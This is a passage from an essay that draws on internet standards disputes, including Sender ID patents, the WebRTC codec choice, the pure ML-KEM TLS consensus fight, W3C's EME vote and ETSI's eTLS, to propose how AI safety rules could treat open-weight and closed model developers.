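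The IETF closed MARID on 22 September 2004. The IESG's *WG Action* (2004), the closing notice from the IETF's steering group, puts basic technical disagreement first and says that patents and licences made it harder to resolve. In *Re: Shuffle those deck chairs!* (2004), Ted Hardie, the IETF official responsible for MARID, called the patent argument a symptom. Hardie thought a group that agreed on the design would have found a way to avoid the patents or live with the licence, whose terms seemed to come from licences the IETF had accepted elsewhere. Instead, people who already disliked Microsoft's approach used the licence as another argument against it.

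The IETF published both schemes as experiments in 2006 and returned to them six years later. *Resolution of the Sender Policy Framework (SPF) and Sender ID Experiments* (RFC 6686; Kucherawy, 2012) reports several surveys. Of a million popular domains, 395,659 had published a record in SPF's format and 5,291 had published one in Sender ID's own format. Fewer than 3% of the records retrieved across the research specified Microsoft's algorithm. A website promoting Sender ID listed 13 commercial products that supported it and no free open-source ones, whereas SPF had support from both commercial and free open-source products.

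These figures fit the theory that the licence killed Sender ID, but they do not prove it. SPF already had many users before it reached the IETF. The two schemes also gave the same answer about 80% of the time in one analysis and more than 95% in another, so there was little to gain from adopting Sender ID as well. Kucherawy concluded that a shortage of software did not determine which scheme people chose. It is safer to conclude that major open-source projects may be unable to accept a patent licence even when it is free and the patent holder is willing to grant it.

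In July 2005 Apache ran into similar trouble with WS-Security, a security standard that was free to implement but required a non-transferable licence from Microsoft and IBM.

### A test for any duty

Anyone could join MARID's mailing list, so open-source developers had easier access there than at W3C. That access helped them little, because the terms that excluded them were in a licence that the working group did not control. At W3C, three outsiders among about fifty people ended up with terms they could mostly accept.

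The licences were more alike than these outcomes suggest. Apache objected that recipients could not pass on Microsoft's licence and that it covered only implementations of the standard, but W3C's policy allows both restrictions. However, the W3C licence must be available to everyone in the world, with no further conditions except customary ones such as choice of law, while Microsoft required each redistributor to sign. A fee on each copy creates a similar problem, because someone must count the copies.

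These cases suggest testing each duty in a proposed rule by asking whether a developer could comply without controlling copies of its work or knowing who holds them. A duty fails this test if it depends on the cooperation of someone who downloaded the model, however small the request. W3C applied a similar idea to individuals by requiring invited experts to license only the patents they control.

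A duty can pass the test without being useful. A developer can easily attach a licence that forbids harmful uses, as some have, but Partnership on AI's *Risk Mitigation Strategies for the Open Foundation Model Value Chain* warns that such licences are hard to enforce and may drive users to models with fewer restrictions. Partnership on AI, a non-profit group of companies, researchers and civil society organisations, drew up its list of 15 measures after a workshop with the code-hosting site GitHub in April 2024. The list gives the original developer a leading role in 12 measures and leaves the other three to hosting services, people who adapt models and people who build applications.

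### The 2024 argument over NIST's draft

Open-source groups made much the same point when the American government first drafted guidance on the misuse of advanced models. The AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published the draft, NIST AI 800-1, in July 2024. It set out seven objectives for developers, from anticipating misuse to responding to it after release.

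Mozilla's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* objected that the draft assumed a model that one organisation controls and offers through an online service. Mozilla, which makes the open-source browser Firefox, also thought the practices would be too burdensome for everyone outside a few very large companies. It proposed that NIST describe "gradients of access", running from a chat window through fine-tuning to a full download, and set out the risks of each step. This idea is useful for a drafting group because its members can describe what users can do to a model instead of arguing about whether it is "open".

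The AI Alliance, a coalition of companies, universities and non-profit groups that promotes open AI development, reviewed the draft objective by objective. It accepted that open developers should identify the most serious risks, try to provoke harmful behaviour before release, fine-tune the model to reduce it, and supply guides and safety tools. It thought an objective on preventing theft made little sense for weights that a developer intends to publish. It objected most strongly to the recommendations that developers be able to withdraw access and monitor use, which it called inconsistent with the nature of open models. It suggested instead that developers provide channels for reporting bad outputs, reward people who find flaws, and commit to fixing problems on a continuing basis.

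Both organisations had an interest in light rules for open models. The AI Alliance mostly described what open developers cannot do, and it did not show that its substitutes would prevent the same harm. A channel for reporting bad outputs helps when a model gives bad advice by accident, but not when a criminal gets the output he wanted, because he will not report it. The AI Alliance's general principle that each duty should go to whoever is best placed to carry it out is sound, but it does not help with a model running on a private machine, where nobody is well placed.

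NIST published a second version of the draft in January 2025, with more guidance on marginal risk and on what companies other than the original developer should do. The AI Alliance had asked for both.

### The test applied, duty by duty

The table applies the compliance test to eight duties common in proposals for AI safety rules. The middle column is for a developer that has published the weights or is about to.

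| Duty | Can a developer with no control over copies comply? | What a shared rule could require |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Yes. The developer tests the model before publishing it. | Tests by both kinds of developer, including tests of the model without its safeguards when the weights will be public |
| Training-data filtering | Yes. The effect is in the weights, so it goes with every copy. | The same filtering for both, with a report of what the developer removed |
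| Documentation | Yes. The developer publishes it with the model. | The same documents from both. Hosting sites can display them, but nobody can make users read them. |
| Staged release | Yes, until the last stage. The developer can offer a hosted version first, but cannot reverse publication. | A period of hosted access, with stated conditions for moving to the next stage |
| User identity checks | No. A hosting site can ask for a login, but people can share the file afterwards. | Checks by any company that runs the model for customers, whoever trained it |
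| Monitoring | No, for copies on other people's machines. | Monitoring by companies that run the model, and a reporting channel and a watch on public forums by the developer |
| Patching | In part. The developer can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. | A deadline for publishing a fix and a warning, and for hosting sites to replace the old version |
| Withdrawal | No. The developer can delete only the copies it controls. | Deletion by the developer and hosting sites, with a public notice of the reason |

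The duties that open-weight developers can meet mostly apply before release, while those they can't meet mostly apply afterwards. They therefore have to do nearly all their safety work in advance, without seeing how people will use the model. Partnership on AI reports a suggestion that open models should meet a higher standard of evaluation for this reason.

Staged release deserves more attention because it gives an open-weight developer some of the information that a closed developer collects all the time. A developer that runs its model as an online service for three months can see what people try to do with it before deciding whether to publish the weights. Partnership on AI's earlier guidance recommended starting this way for models with new and poorly understood abilities. Open-source users have to wait, and thieves could steal the weights in the meantime, but the developer gets evidence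 it cannot get in a laboratory.

How well identity checks and monitoring work for open-weight models depends largely on where people run the models. A company that runs a downloaded model for its customers can see their requests, just as a closed developer can. Strong models need expensive hardware, so many people may prefer to use such a service, although Partnership on AI found it unclear how many do. A rule for these companies would cover those users but miss anyone determined enough to use their own machines.

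### Where the comparison with patents fails

W3C could abolish patent fees for everyone without weakening its standards, because a web page looks the same whether or not somebody collects a royalty on the technique that displays it. Only the patent holders would lose income. A safeguard, by contrast, may be the whole purpose of an AI rule. If a standards group dropped a monitoring requirement because open-weight developers cannot meet it, the rule would treat everyone equally, but users of closed models would be less safe.

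Closed developers can also argue that open-weight developers cause their own difficulty by choosing to publish. Microsoft could have made the same argument against Apache, which had also chosen its way of working. But Apache's choice put nobody outside the software business at risk, whereas publishing a dangerous model endangers people who had no say in the decision. A standards group should therefore be slower to excuse a developer from a safeguard than W3C was to excuse volunteers from a fee.

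When a duty fails the test, the group has to find out what harm the duty prevents and whether something else would prevent it. Suppose a draft rule requires developers to verify the identity of anyone seeking advanced help with viruses. An open-weight developer cannot do this, but it could remove the most dangerous virology from the training data so that users could get less of it from the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reviewed evidence that such filtering works well, but that evidence compares filtering with defences added after training, not with identity checks. Filtering would also deny legitimate virologists help that identity checks would let them keep.

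Some duties may have no substitute. A model that is very good at programming is probably also good at finding security flaws to attack, and a developer could hardly remove the second ability without damaging the first. The group would then have to let open-weight developers publish without an equivalent safeguard or tell them not to publish above some level of ability. That choice depends partly on marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what is already available. If a similar model can already be downloaded, monitoring a closed model will not stop a determined attacker, who can use the downloadable one. But this argument cannot justify publishing the first such model.

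The steps in W3C's exception procedure are a good model for these cases. A group writing an AI rule could start from the presumption that both open-weight and closed developers must be able to meet every duty. If a developer showed that it could not meet one, the group would first try to redesign the duty, as W3C's engineers try to design around a patent. It would then look for someone else who could perform it, such as a hosting site. If neither worked, it could keep the duty only after publishing its reasons and inviting comment. Open-weight developers and people who can speak for those at risk should have a right to sit on the panel that decides. W3C's invited experts have no such right.

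Perens's reasoning about patent holders would apply to open-weight developers in such a process. Patent holders gave up some income because they wanted W3C's name on their standards, and the negotiators stopped asking for more when they thought the patent holders would leave. A developer who can publish weights from a country without the safety rule gets much less from a standards body's approval. If the group keeps a duty that this developer cannot meet, it should expect the developer to leave, and work out beforehand how much protection the rule would give without that developer.

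## Settling a choice by rough consensus

If a group wants to keep a duty that some developers cannot meet, someone has to decide when the debate is over. In an IETF working group, the chair does this by judging whether the group has reached rough consensus. *On Consensus and Humming in the IETF* (Resnick, 2014), published as RFC 7282, gives the fullest account of how a chair should judge this. The IETF published it as advice, so it does not bind chairs, which became important in a later dispute.

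### How a chair judges

Suppose a group has to choose between two data formats, A and B. If the chair asks whether everyone is happy with A, and then with B, the two may draw equally many objections, and the chair may conclude that the group is stuck. Resnick suggests asking whether anyone cannot live with A, and why. People who merely prefer B will have little to say in response, so the group can concentrate on why others think A will fail.

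Sometimes the group changes the design to meet an objection, or persuades the objector that the problem is minor. Often it does neither. For example, everyone may agree that protocol Y is more elegant than protocol X, but most of the group may still prefer X because working code for something similar already exists. If the group considers the objection and chooses X anyway, it has addressed the objection without accommodating it, and the consensus is rough. The chair must be satisfied that the group really considered the point and that the chosen design still does its job. Someone must also explain to the objector why the group is going ahead, which takes more than many people repeating that the objection is invalid.

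This makes the number of people on each side matter much less than it would in a vote. If a hundred people endorse a protocol and five warn that it will congest the network, there is no consensus until somebody answers their warning. Resnick also describes the reverse case, in which a participant whose favourite algorithm the group has examined and rejected gets a hundred colleagues to write in supporting it. The chair asks each of them for new information and, if none comes, may go ahead despite the hundred messages. The IETF also has a practical reason not to vote, since it has no members and nobody could say who was entitled to vote.

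At meetings, chairs sometimes ask people to hum for or against a proposal. A hum gives the chair a sense of how strongly the room feels without producing a number that could be mistaken for a result. Resnick wants chairs to use hums to decide which proposal to discuss first, and mentions groups that tossed a coin instead. The wording and order of the questions can change how people hum, and some people hum louder than others. Final decisions belong on the mailing list, where people who missed the meeting can still object.

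Resnick distrusts two kinds of agreement. In one, a minority gives up because it is tired of arguing. In the other, each side drops its objection to the other's proposal and the group adopts both. Either way, the chair sees no more opposition even though the flaws in the proposals remain.

Someone who thinks the chair has judged wrongly can complain to the chair, then to the area director who supervises the group, then to the steering group (the IESG), and finally to the Internet Architecture Board (IAB). According to the IAB's statement on submitting appeals, an appeal to the IAB must identify the decision, the grounds and the remedy sought, and must arrive within two months of the decision becoming public. The IAB can annul a decision of the steering group. BTW Media's *The appeal that takes longer than the implementation* points out that a successful appeal may come too late to change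 anything if the IETF's own bodies are slow, while an appellant who waits too long loses the right to appeal.

### The codec that every browser had to support

WebRTC lets people make video calls from a web browser without installing anything else. A codec compresses the video for sending and decompresses it on arrival. Two browsers with no codec in common cannot show each other's video, so the IETF's WebRTC group wanted to choose at least one that every browser must support.

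The two serious candidates were H.264 and VP8. H.264 was already in most phones and video-conferencing equipment, often built into the chips, but many companies held patents on it. A licensing agency, MPEG LA, charged about 20 cents for each copy beyond the first 100,000 a year. Google offered VP8 for free. Mozilla and other open-source developers objected to H.264's fees, as open-source developers had objected to paid licences at W3C. Companies that had built their products around H.264 objected that few chips could handle VP8 and doubted that it was really free. In March 2013 a group of patent holders granted Google a licence that it could pass on to every user of VP8. In the same month Nokia listed dozens of patents that it believed VP8 used and declined to promise licences for them.

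The group made no decision at its March 2013 meeting. It tried again in Vancouver that November, where the chairs asked for hums and found no rough consensus for either codec. They then polled the mailing list on many alternatives, including requiring H.261, a codec from the late 1980s whose patents had expired but whose picture quality was poor. The poll did not settle the choice either.

By Resnick's standard, the chairs were right not to declare a winner. Both objections were substantive, and engineers could not answer them by improving the design. A volunteer project still could not pay the fees, and a company that Nokia sued over VP8 could not defend itself by citing the working group's opinion.

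About a week before the Vancouver meeting, Cisco had made an offer that answered part of the first objection. It would publish the source code of its own H.264 codec, compile it into a module called OpenH264, and pay MPEG LA's fees for every copy downloaded from Cisco. MPEG LA capped the fees at $6.5 million a year per company at the time, so Cisco knew the most it would have to pay. Cisco also sold conferencing equipment that used H.264 and wanted browsers to be able to connect to it. Mozilla accepted, and since 2014 Firefox has downloaded the module from Cisco's servers after installation.

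The fetching was necessary because Cisco's payment covered only the copies that Cisco distributed. Anyone may change the source code, but whoever passes on a modified version has to deal with the patents alone. Apache had turned down Microsoft's Sender ID licence partly because recipients could not pass on their rights, and OpenH264 has the same limitation. Fedora, a free operating system, uses an awkward workaround in which its volunteers build the module and send it to Cisco, which hosts it for Fedora's users.

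The group finally agreed in November 2014 to require both codecs, and the IETF published the rule in 2016 as RFC 7742 (Roach (2016), *WebRTC Video*). It has separate requirements for three classes of product:

| Class of product | Duty |
|---|---|
| Browsers | Support both VP8 and H.264. The group did not plan to reconsider this. |
| Other products that claim to meet the full WebRTC specifications, such as a calling app | Support both if they handle video. If one codec proved to be royalty-free, the group intended to keep that one and make the other optional. |
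| "WebRTC-compatible" products, which can communicate with the others without claiming to meet every requirement, such as a gateway to an older phone system | Support any codec they like. The group only advised including one of the two. |

Bortzmeyer (2016), in *RFC 7742 : WebRTC Video Processing and Codec Requirements*, calls the choice, which followed a very long and bitter debate, more political than technical. The choice is also close to the trade that Resnick had warned against a few months earlier, in which each side stops objecting and the group adopts both proposals. Both original objections remained, because Google and Mozilla had to support a codec with patent fees, and Cisco, Microsoft and Apple had to support one that Nokia said infringed its patents. Makers of small products were worst off, because they needed two codecs and possibly a licence but lacked the resources of a browser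 company.

The compromise nevertheless worked fairly well, and all the major browsers ended up complying. Firefox supported both codecs almost at once, Chrome added H.264 in 2016 and Microsoft's Edge added VP8 in 2017. Apple's Safari began supporting WebRTC in 2017 with only H.264, and broke the rule without penalty for about a year and a half before adding VP8 in 2019. Chrome's open-source base, Chromium, still leaves H.264 out of its standard build because of the patents. Services have since moved many calls to newer codecs, and the two required ones remain as a fallback. The IETF's list of appeals to its steering group includes none about the codec decision.

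### Encryption without a backup

The chairs of the TLS working group faced a similar split in 2025 and 2026, but they declared rough consensus while prominent critics still objected. TLS is the protocol that encrypts HTTPS connections. When a browser connects to a website, the two first agree on a secret key, usually by a method based on elliptic curves. A large quantum computer could break that method, so an eavesdropper could record traffic now and decrypt it once such a computer exists. A newer method, ML-KEM, should resist quantum computers, but cryptographers have had less time to look for flaws in it.

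The cautious solution is to combine both methods, so that an attacker has to break both. This hybrid is now an IETF standard, RFC 10024. It protects about 70% of the browser traffic that reaches the network company Cloudflare, according to figures in Kernel-Error's *Post-Quantum-TLS wird ernst* (2026). The dispute is about a separate draft that uses ML-KEM alone.

Lee (2026), in *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG*, an email to a cryptography list, argued that the older method adds only 32 bytes and less than a millisecond, so dropping it gains almost nothing. Dukhovni (2026) replied that the draft only gives a stable description to people who have already chosen to use ML-KEM alone. The IETF would publish it as an informational document and not mark the method as recommended. Ivezic (2026), in *Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call*, added that some procurement rules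 require ML-KEM alone and that two other standards bodies asked the IETF to publish. None of the objectors claims that ML-KEM is broken. They disagree with the supporters about how much protection to keep against a flaw that nobody has found, which is both a technical question and a question of acceptable risk.

The working group was asked about the draft four times. A last call is a final request for objections before a draft moves on.

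| Call | Result |
|---|---|
| Adoption as a working group draft, April 2025 | The chairs declared consensus. |
| First last call, ended November 2025 | The chairs found no consensus to publish the draft as it stood. |
| Second last call | The draft did not move on, and the chairs held a third call. |
| Third last call, 24 June to 8 July 2026 | The chairs declared rough consensus on 19 July. |

The adoption call produced the longest series of appeals. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein complained on the day the chairs announced the result. An area director defended the result by citing 67 responses, a "vast majority" in favour and a few dissenting opinions. On the blog cr.yp.to (2025), Bernstein counted 20 people clearly in favour, 2 conditionally in favour and 7 clearly opposed. He accepted that this was a majority but denied that it was consensus.

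The steering group denied Bernstein's first appeal in 2025 without considering its substance, and told Bernstein to refile with the area directors (IESG, *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft*, 2025). After a second appeal, the group asked for a fresh evaluation of the call, which reached the same conclusion as the chairs (IETF 2025). In April 2026 Bernstein asked the IAB to undo the adoption and everything that followed from it (cr.yp.to 2026). The IAB denied that appeal on 30 June, more than a year after the adoption, with the third last call already under way.

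Some people in the working group's debate then read more into the IAB's answer than it contained, so the IAB issued a clarification, which Wouters (2026), an area director at the time of the adoption, posted to the cryptography list. The IAB had found that the area director's first description of the adoption call was inaccurate, but it had not found bad faith. It had found no reason to think that the chairs had exceeded the discretion that RFC 2418, the IETF's rules for working groups, gives them, but it had not decided whether there was consensus. Such an appeal tests whether the chairs were entitled to make the judgment, so it can fail even if the people hearing it would have judged differently.

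The third last call raised the question of whose opinions count. The chairs put support at "roughly 7/10" among existing participants and people with demonstrated expertise. Fabiana Da Pieve, who leads the European Commission's team on post-quantum cryptography, asked how they had reached that figure. Joseph Salowey, one of the chairs, answered that the emails were public, that no particular number defines rough consensus, and that the chairs would not release further analysis. Someone else on the cryptography list argued that chairs may ignore dozens of people who turn up in July to register opposition.

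By Resnick's account, the chairs did not have to count the newcomers. But Resnick would let a chair dismiss newcomers only for having nothing informed to add, and would require an answer to a serious objection even from somebody who raised it once and disappeared. A fraction cannot show that the group answered the objections. It did answer some. The chairs had a new warning about random numbers added in response to one critic, and another critic said that an earlier revision had resolved all his technical objections. Tanja Lange, a cryptographer, wrote that the group had addressed none of hers. Ivezic thinks the decision to publish was defensible but faults the chairs for citing a fraction and then refusing to explain it. That seems right to me as a matter of procedure, since a short list of the main objections, each with the group's answer, would have been more persuasive than the number.

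The steering group opened the draft to comments from the whole IETF until 13 August 2026. On 19 August, the IETF's list of appeals had no entries filed after 8 July, so nobody had yet appealed to the steering group against the July declaration. The draft, Connolly (2026), *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3*, was still unpublished in September. Kernel-Error's list of recent milestones, dated 6 December, includes the hybrid standard but no standard for ML-KEM alone, which suggests the IETF had not published one by then.

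The dispute has strained the appeals process. The steering group lists nine appeals from the start of 2015 to November 2024, and fifteen from December 2024 to July 2026. Bernstein filed eleven of those fifteen. The process relies on volunteers to answer appeals, so it can handle only a limited number, whatever their merits.

A body writing AI safety rules should expect worse, because its decisions could stop a company from releasing a product. The WebRTC chairs included employees of Google and Cisco, which wanted different codecs. An AI body would do better to choose chairs whose employers neither publish weights nor sell access to closed models. It will also receive many messages written by AI. In *Artificial Intelligence in Standards Participation*, Nottingham warns that AI-generated drafts are already flooding IETF groups and that the effort of writing a draft used to show that a participant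 was serious. Asking for reasons used to expose people recruited to add their names, as in Resnick's example of the hundred colleagues, but it works less well when a chatbot can give each of them a plausible argument.

### Three compromises and their use in AI rules

The WebRTC group broke its deadlock by requiring both codecs, relying on Cisco to pay for one of them, and giving different duties to different classes of product. Each measure has a counterpart in rules for AI models, but none transfers completely.

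Requiring both worked because a browser can contain two codecs without them interfering with each other, and the same is true of tests. A rule could require every developer to test a model with its safeguards in place and again with them removed. Open-weight developers need the second test because users can strip out the safeguards, and closed developers have reason to run it in case someone steals the weights. Each side would pay for some testing it considers less relevant to its own products, much as Google paid for H.264.

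Requiring both fails for safeguards that depend on controlling copies, such as withdrawing a model, because a rule that required them of everyone would forbid publishing model weights. It is useful for tests and reports, but even there it burdens small developers proportionately more. For example, a small laboratory may not have the computing power and specialists to retrain a model for harm and see what an attacker could achieve.

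Someone else could pay for that. A government institute or a large company could run the tests for small developers, or publish filters that any company hosting a model could use. Meta already publishes one, Llama Guard, which classifies requests and answers as safe or unsafe. Cisco's case suggests that a private company might volunteer if it has a commercial reason to want a common standard and its costs are limited, as the cap on fees limited Cisco's. A closed developer might pay to have its open-weight rivals tested if the alternative were a rule that bound only closed developers. It should not run the tests itself, though, because it would be handling a competitor's unreleased model.

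Cisco's fee solved the patent problem because the patent holders in the pool then had no further claim on the people using its module. Paying for a test, however, only reveals how dangerous a model is. If the model fails, the developer still has to decide what to do, and nobody can buy a safeguard that stays in place after an attacker retrains the weights. Small developers would also depend on the payer, as Firefox depends on Cisco. A rule should state what happens if the funding stops, or developers could be left with a duty they accepted only because it was free.

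Assigning different duties to different classes may be the most useful of the three, because a rule could then require more testing from those who publish weights and monitoring from those who host models. Mozilla's gradients of access could define the classes.

The danger is that developers will choose the class with the lightest duties. RFC 7742 could leave WebRTC-compatible products free to use any codec because the maker of such a product bears most of the consequences if its calls don't connect. When an AI developer avoids a safeguard, other people bear the consequences. A similar exemption is reasonable for open-weight or closed models too weak to cause serious harm. For stronger models, the group writing the rule would have to show, rather than assume, that each class's duties reduce the risk to a similar level.

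RFC 7742 also contained a promise to drop one codec for non-browser products if the other proved to be free of patent fees. An AI rule could similarly require extra testing of open-weight models until independent testers showed that safeguards built into the weights survive determined retraining, and then reduce the requirement. The rule should specify in advance what evidence is needed and who will judge it, which the WebRTC group's phrase "compelling evidence" did not do.

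## What the losing side does next

The WebRTC group's compromise kept Mozilla, Google and Cisco inside one standard. Other disputes end with a clear loser, which must accept the result or leave. In September 2017 W3C approved a browser interface for copy protection over the objections of digital-rights groups and many security researchers. Six months later the IETF turned down American banks that wanted to keep reading the encrypted traffic on their own networks. Some of the losers in both disputes left, which did the standards little harm, but a developer that leaves an agreement on AI safety could do much more harm.

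### Copy protection in the browser

Film studios and streaming services rely on digital rights management (DRM), software that lets customers watch a video but is meant to prevent copying. Browsers once could not play these videos on their own, so people installed plugins, separate programs that often had security holes. Encrypted Media Extensions (EME) replaced the plugins with a standard interface.

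When somebody opens a film on Netflix, the page checks whether the browser has a suitable decryption program, called a content decryption module. The module creates a licence request, which the page forwards to Netflix's server. The server checks the subscription and sends back a key, which passes through the page and the browser in a form that only the module can read. The module then decrypts the film.

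EME standardises the messages and leaves the module to its maker. W3C (2017) says that the standard requires no particular module, and that browsers need only support a simple method called Clear Key, which open-source programs can include. But Clear Key exposes the key to the page, so it gives a film studio little protection. To play Netflix, a browser needs a module such as Google's Widevine. Widevine's code is secret, and Google decides who may distribute it.

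Hollywood's trade association wanted DRM in the web's standards and Netflix strongly backed it, according to Techdirt's *EFF Resigns From W3C After DRM In HTML Is Approved In Secret Vote* (2017). In W3C's *On EME in HTML5* (2017), its director, Tim Berners-Lee, explained that he went along because W3C is not a court and could not stop DRM by refusing to work on it. He said that if W3C refused, studios would push viewers out of the browser, which can run the DRM module in a sandbox that limits what it can reach on the user's computer. The IETF had heard much the same argument about wiretapping, that somebody would build the feature anyway, and had still declined.

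### A promise not to sue researchers

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group and W3C member, first objected to the whole project. When that failed, it offered a compromise. Section 1201 of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act, like similar laws in Europe and Canada, prohibits bypassing DRM even for otherwise lawful purposes. According to its resignation letter, EFF offered to drop its opposition if W3C's members promised not to sue under these laws unless they also had another legal claim.

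Under this covenant, a company could still sue a pirate who broke the module to sell copies of a film, because that infringes copyright, but not a researcher who broke it to show that it leaked viewers' data. EFF presented the covenant as an extension of W3C's existing intellectual property policies, under which members already gave up some patent income in exchange for a common standard.

W3C's leaders said that EME improved on other forms of DRM in privacy, accessibility and openness to new companies. EFF (2017) argued in its appeal that each benefit depended on the covenant. A sandbox protects privacy only if outsiders are allowed to look for flaws in it. Software could scan all of Netflix's films for flashing lights that trigger epileptic seizures, but it would have to bypass the DRM to do so. Companies could get a decryption module only by promising to avoid lawful conduct that established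 firms disliked, which would make it hard for a newcomer to offer anything new.

W3C said the overwhelming majority of participants had rejected the covenant. EFF complained that W3C had never put the question to its members. Both may be right, since the group that wrote EME included only a small part of the membership. EFF added that W3C's leaders had offered only a nonbinding discussion group, which was due to report long after EME was finished.

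Members began reviewing the EME text in March 2017, and Berners-Lee overruled their objections in July. EFF filed what it called the first appeal against a director's decision in W3C's history. More than 5% of members supported holding a vote, according to a notice by W3C staff member Mercier (2017). EFF had wanted the ballot to ask whether W3C should negotiate a covenant before approving EME, but the ballot asked members to approve or reject the decision. Members who wanted EME with a covenant had to vote against EME and hope that the talks W3C promised if EME was rejected would produce one.

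| Vote | Members | Share of all 185 ballots | Share without abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the decision | 108 | 58.4% | 65.5% |
| Against | 57 | 30.8% | 34.5% |
| Abstaining | 20 | 10.8% | – |

Members who voted supported the decision by nearly two to one, but W3C had more than 400 members, so fewer than half voted and at most 27% of the membership backed it. Under the IETF's rough consensus, the margin would have mattered less than whether somebody had answered the objection about researchers. W3C never gave them the legal protection they asked for. W3C's *Reflections on the EME debate* called the dispute one of the most divisive in its history. W3C published the standard on 18 September 2017, and EFF resigned.

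### What open-source browsers did

Three years before the vote, Mozilla (2014) announced that Firefox would use a closed module from Adobe, which already had contracts with the major content providers. If Firefox could not play Netflix, it would probably have lost many users to browsers that could. Mozilla wrapped the module in an open-source sandbox that kept it from accessing the user's hard drive. Firefox also began downloading Cisco's video codec in 2014, so its developers were getting used to depending on other companies' modules.

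Smaller projects could not always make the same choice. In *I tried creating a web browser, and Google blocked me*, Samuel Maddock describes spending two years on Metastream, an open-source browser that let friends watch videos together. Google took four months to answer the request for a Widevine licence and then refused it. In *The End of Indie Web Browsers*, Maddock reports that even Brave, a browser company founded by the creator of JavaScript, had trouble getting replies.

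Zen, a newer open-source browser, cannot play Netflix or HBO Max because its developer cannot afford the DRM licence and would have to belong to a larger company to apply, according to the technology news site Neowin. The blogger kvibber writes in *Zen Browser* that another project, LibreWolf, rejects DRM on principle. Users of either browser can open a different one to watch Netflix on their computers.

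These cases, though few, support EFF's prediction about newcomers. W3C could reply that the studios would have demanded a closed module with or without a standard. But with the old plugins, users installed the decryption program themselves, and it worked in any browser that accepted plugins. Under EME the browser maker needs the licence, so small projects probably depend more on the module's owner than before.

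EFF's resignation did not reduce the use of EME, because EFF made no browser and the companies that did had already built EME in. W3C lost a member that was willing to file formal objections and could organise others to support them, which could matter in later disputes. EFF said it would keep suing the US government to overturn the law behind the dispute. If it won, researchers would get more than the covenant offered, because the covenant would have bound only W3C's members.

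### Banks that read their own traffic

In the dispute over TLS, commercial firms lost. In older versions of the protocol, a browser could choose a random secret, encrypt it with the server's permanent public key and send it to the server. Anyone who held the matching private key could recover the secret and read the whole conversation, even years later. Banks gave copies of their servers' private keys to monitoring devices, which decrypted copies of the network's traffic to look for malware, fraud and faults.

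A thief who stole the private key could also decrypt recorded traffic, so the IETF removed this method from TLS 1.3, which uses a calculation called Diffie–Hellman. The server picks a random number *b* and sends gᵇ, where *g* is a public value. The browser picks *a* and sends gᵃ. Each can then work out gᵃᵇ, the basis of the encryption key, but an eavesdropper who sees only gᵃ and gᵇ cannot, because the arithmetic is practically impossible to reverse. Both sides then throw away *a* and *b*, so nobody can decrypt a recording afterwards, including the bank that owns the server. Cryptographers call this forward secrecy.

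In September 2016 Andrew Kennedy of BITS, the technology policy arm of an American financial industry association, wrote to the working group on behalf of about 100 large financial companies. The law required these companies to keep readable records of what brokers and some other employees wrote, and much of that writing now travelled over TLS. Their engineers also decrypted traffic between machines to find out why a transaction had failed. Kennedy thought the alternatives were immature or worse. Monitoring software, for example, would run on the computer of the employee the bank was supposed to supervise. He asked the group to delay its last call until it had a workable solution.

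Opponents thought the solution would endanger everyone else. A weaker option in the standard might end up on public websites, accidentally or deliberately, and banks could record what they needed on their own servers, as EFF argued. Some participants then proposed a method that didn't require changing browsers. The server would reuse the same *b* and give a copy to the monitoring devices, and the connection would look like ordinary TLS 1.3 to a browser. At a meeting in Prague in July 2017, the chairs asked whether to work on the problem, and the hum was evenly split, according to an email from Russ Housley (2017).

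Housley, a former IETF chair who was advising the financial firms, returned with a proposal that answered the complaint about secrecy. *TLS 1.3 Option for Negotiation of Visibility in the Datacenter* (Housley and Droms, 2018) would require the browser or other client to agree to inspection before the server sent the connection's secrets, encrypted so that an approved inspector could read them.

The minutes of the London meeting in March 2018 (IETF, 2018) record many objections, including that the client would not know who received the keys and that nobody had analysed the scheme's security as thoroughly as that of TLS 1.3. A security official suggested limiting the scheme to connections between servers inside a data centre. Its supporters declined because some of the machines they had in mind, such as payment terminals in shops, were outside the data centre. *Better Cyber Security Problematic,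 Says US Financial Industry* (Ermert, 2018) reports that Ted Hardie, by then chair of the Internet Architecture Board, warned that governments might order companies to hand over the keys. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, part of the surveillance agency GCHQ, hummed loudly in favour. The chairs found no consensus to adopt the draft, and the next day the steering group approved TLS 1.3 without it.

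BITS accused the IETF of providing "privacy for crooks". Before the meeting, CircleID's *Humming an Open Internet Demise in London* (2018) had called the effects of the IETF's course "overwhelmingly, profoundly adverse".

### ETSI's variant

After the meeting, Housley said the financial industry could take its request to another standards body, such as the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI). ETSI had more than 850 member organisations and was officially recognised by the European Union. According to EFF, it had been working on a variant since 2017, so the banks' side already had an alternative when it lost the argument in London.

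In autumn 2018 ETSI published the variant as Enterprise TLS, or eTLS, and advertised it as "created by industry, for industry" (ETSI 2018). As in the proposal discussed in Prague, the server keeps the same *b* for a day or a week and shares it with the monitoring devices, and ordinary browsers can connect unchanged. Anyone who obtains *b* can decrypt every conversation from that period. The server is supposed to disclose the arrangement in its certificate, the file that proves its identity, but the specification allows exceptions.

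The IETF's security directors objected most strongly to the name. In a formal statement, the IETF (2018) pointed out that it holds the copyright in the TLS specifications and controls changes to them, and that a server that reuses *b* is running a different protocol. ETSI (2017) had told the IETF that it did not plan to use the TLS name. ETSI later relented, and by August 2019 its *Middlebox Security Protocol* (2019) called the variant Enterprise Transport Security, or ETS. ETSI also needed a reserved web address for the protocol from a registry that belonged to the IETF. *Request for well-known URI* (Sonia, 2019) records that when a reviewer found the suffix "ets" too short, ETSI proposed the full name instead.

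There is little evidence of adoption. *Redefining Network Security* (Rutkowski and Eriksson, March 2021), ETSI's own account of this family of protocols, cited sample code and projects that volunteers had built in three days at ETSI's hackathons. One of these added ETS to Wireshark, a program for examining network traffic. Rutkowski, who led ETSI's work on the protocols, and Eriksson still wrote of the day "when ETS is widely supported" and mentioned no bank that used it. ETS also competed with other ways to read TLS 1.3 traffic, offered by security companies such as Nubeva and Netscout. Several of these appear in Pomcor's *TLS Traffic Visibility*.

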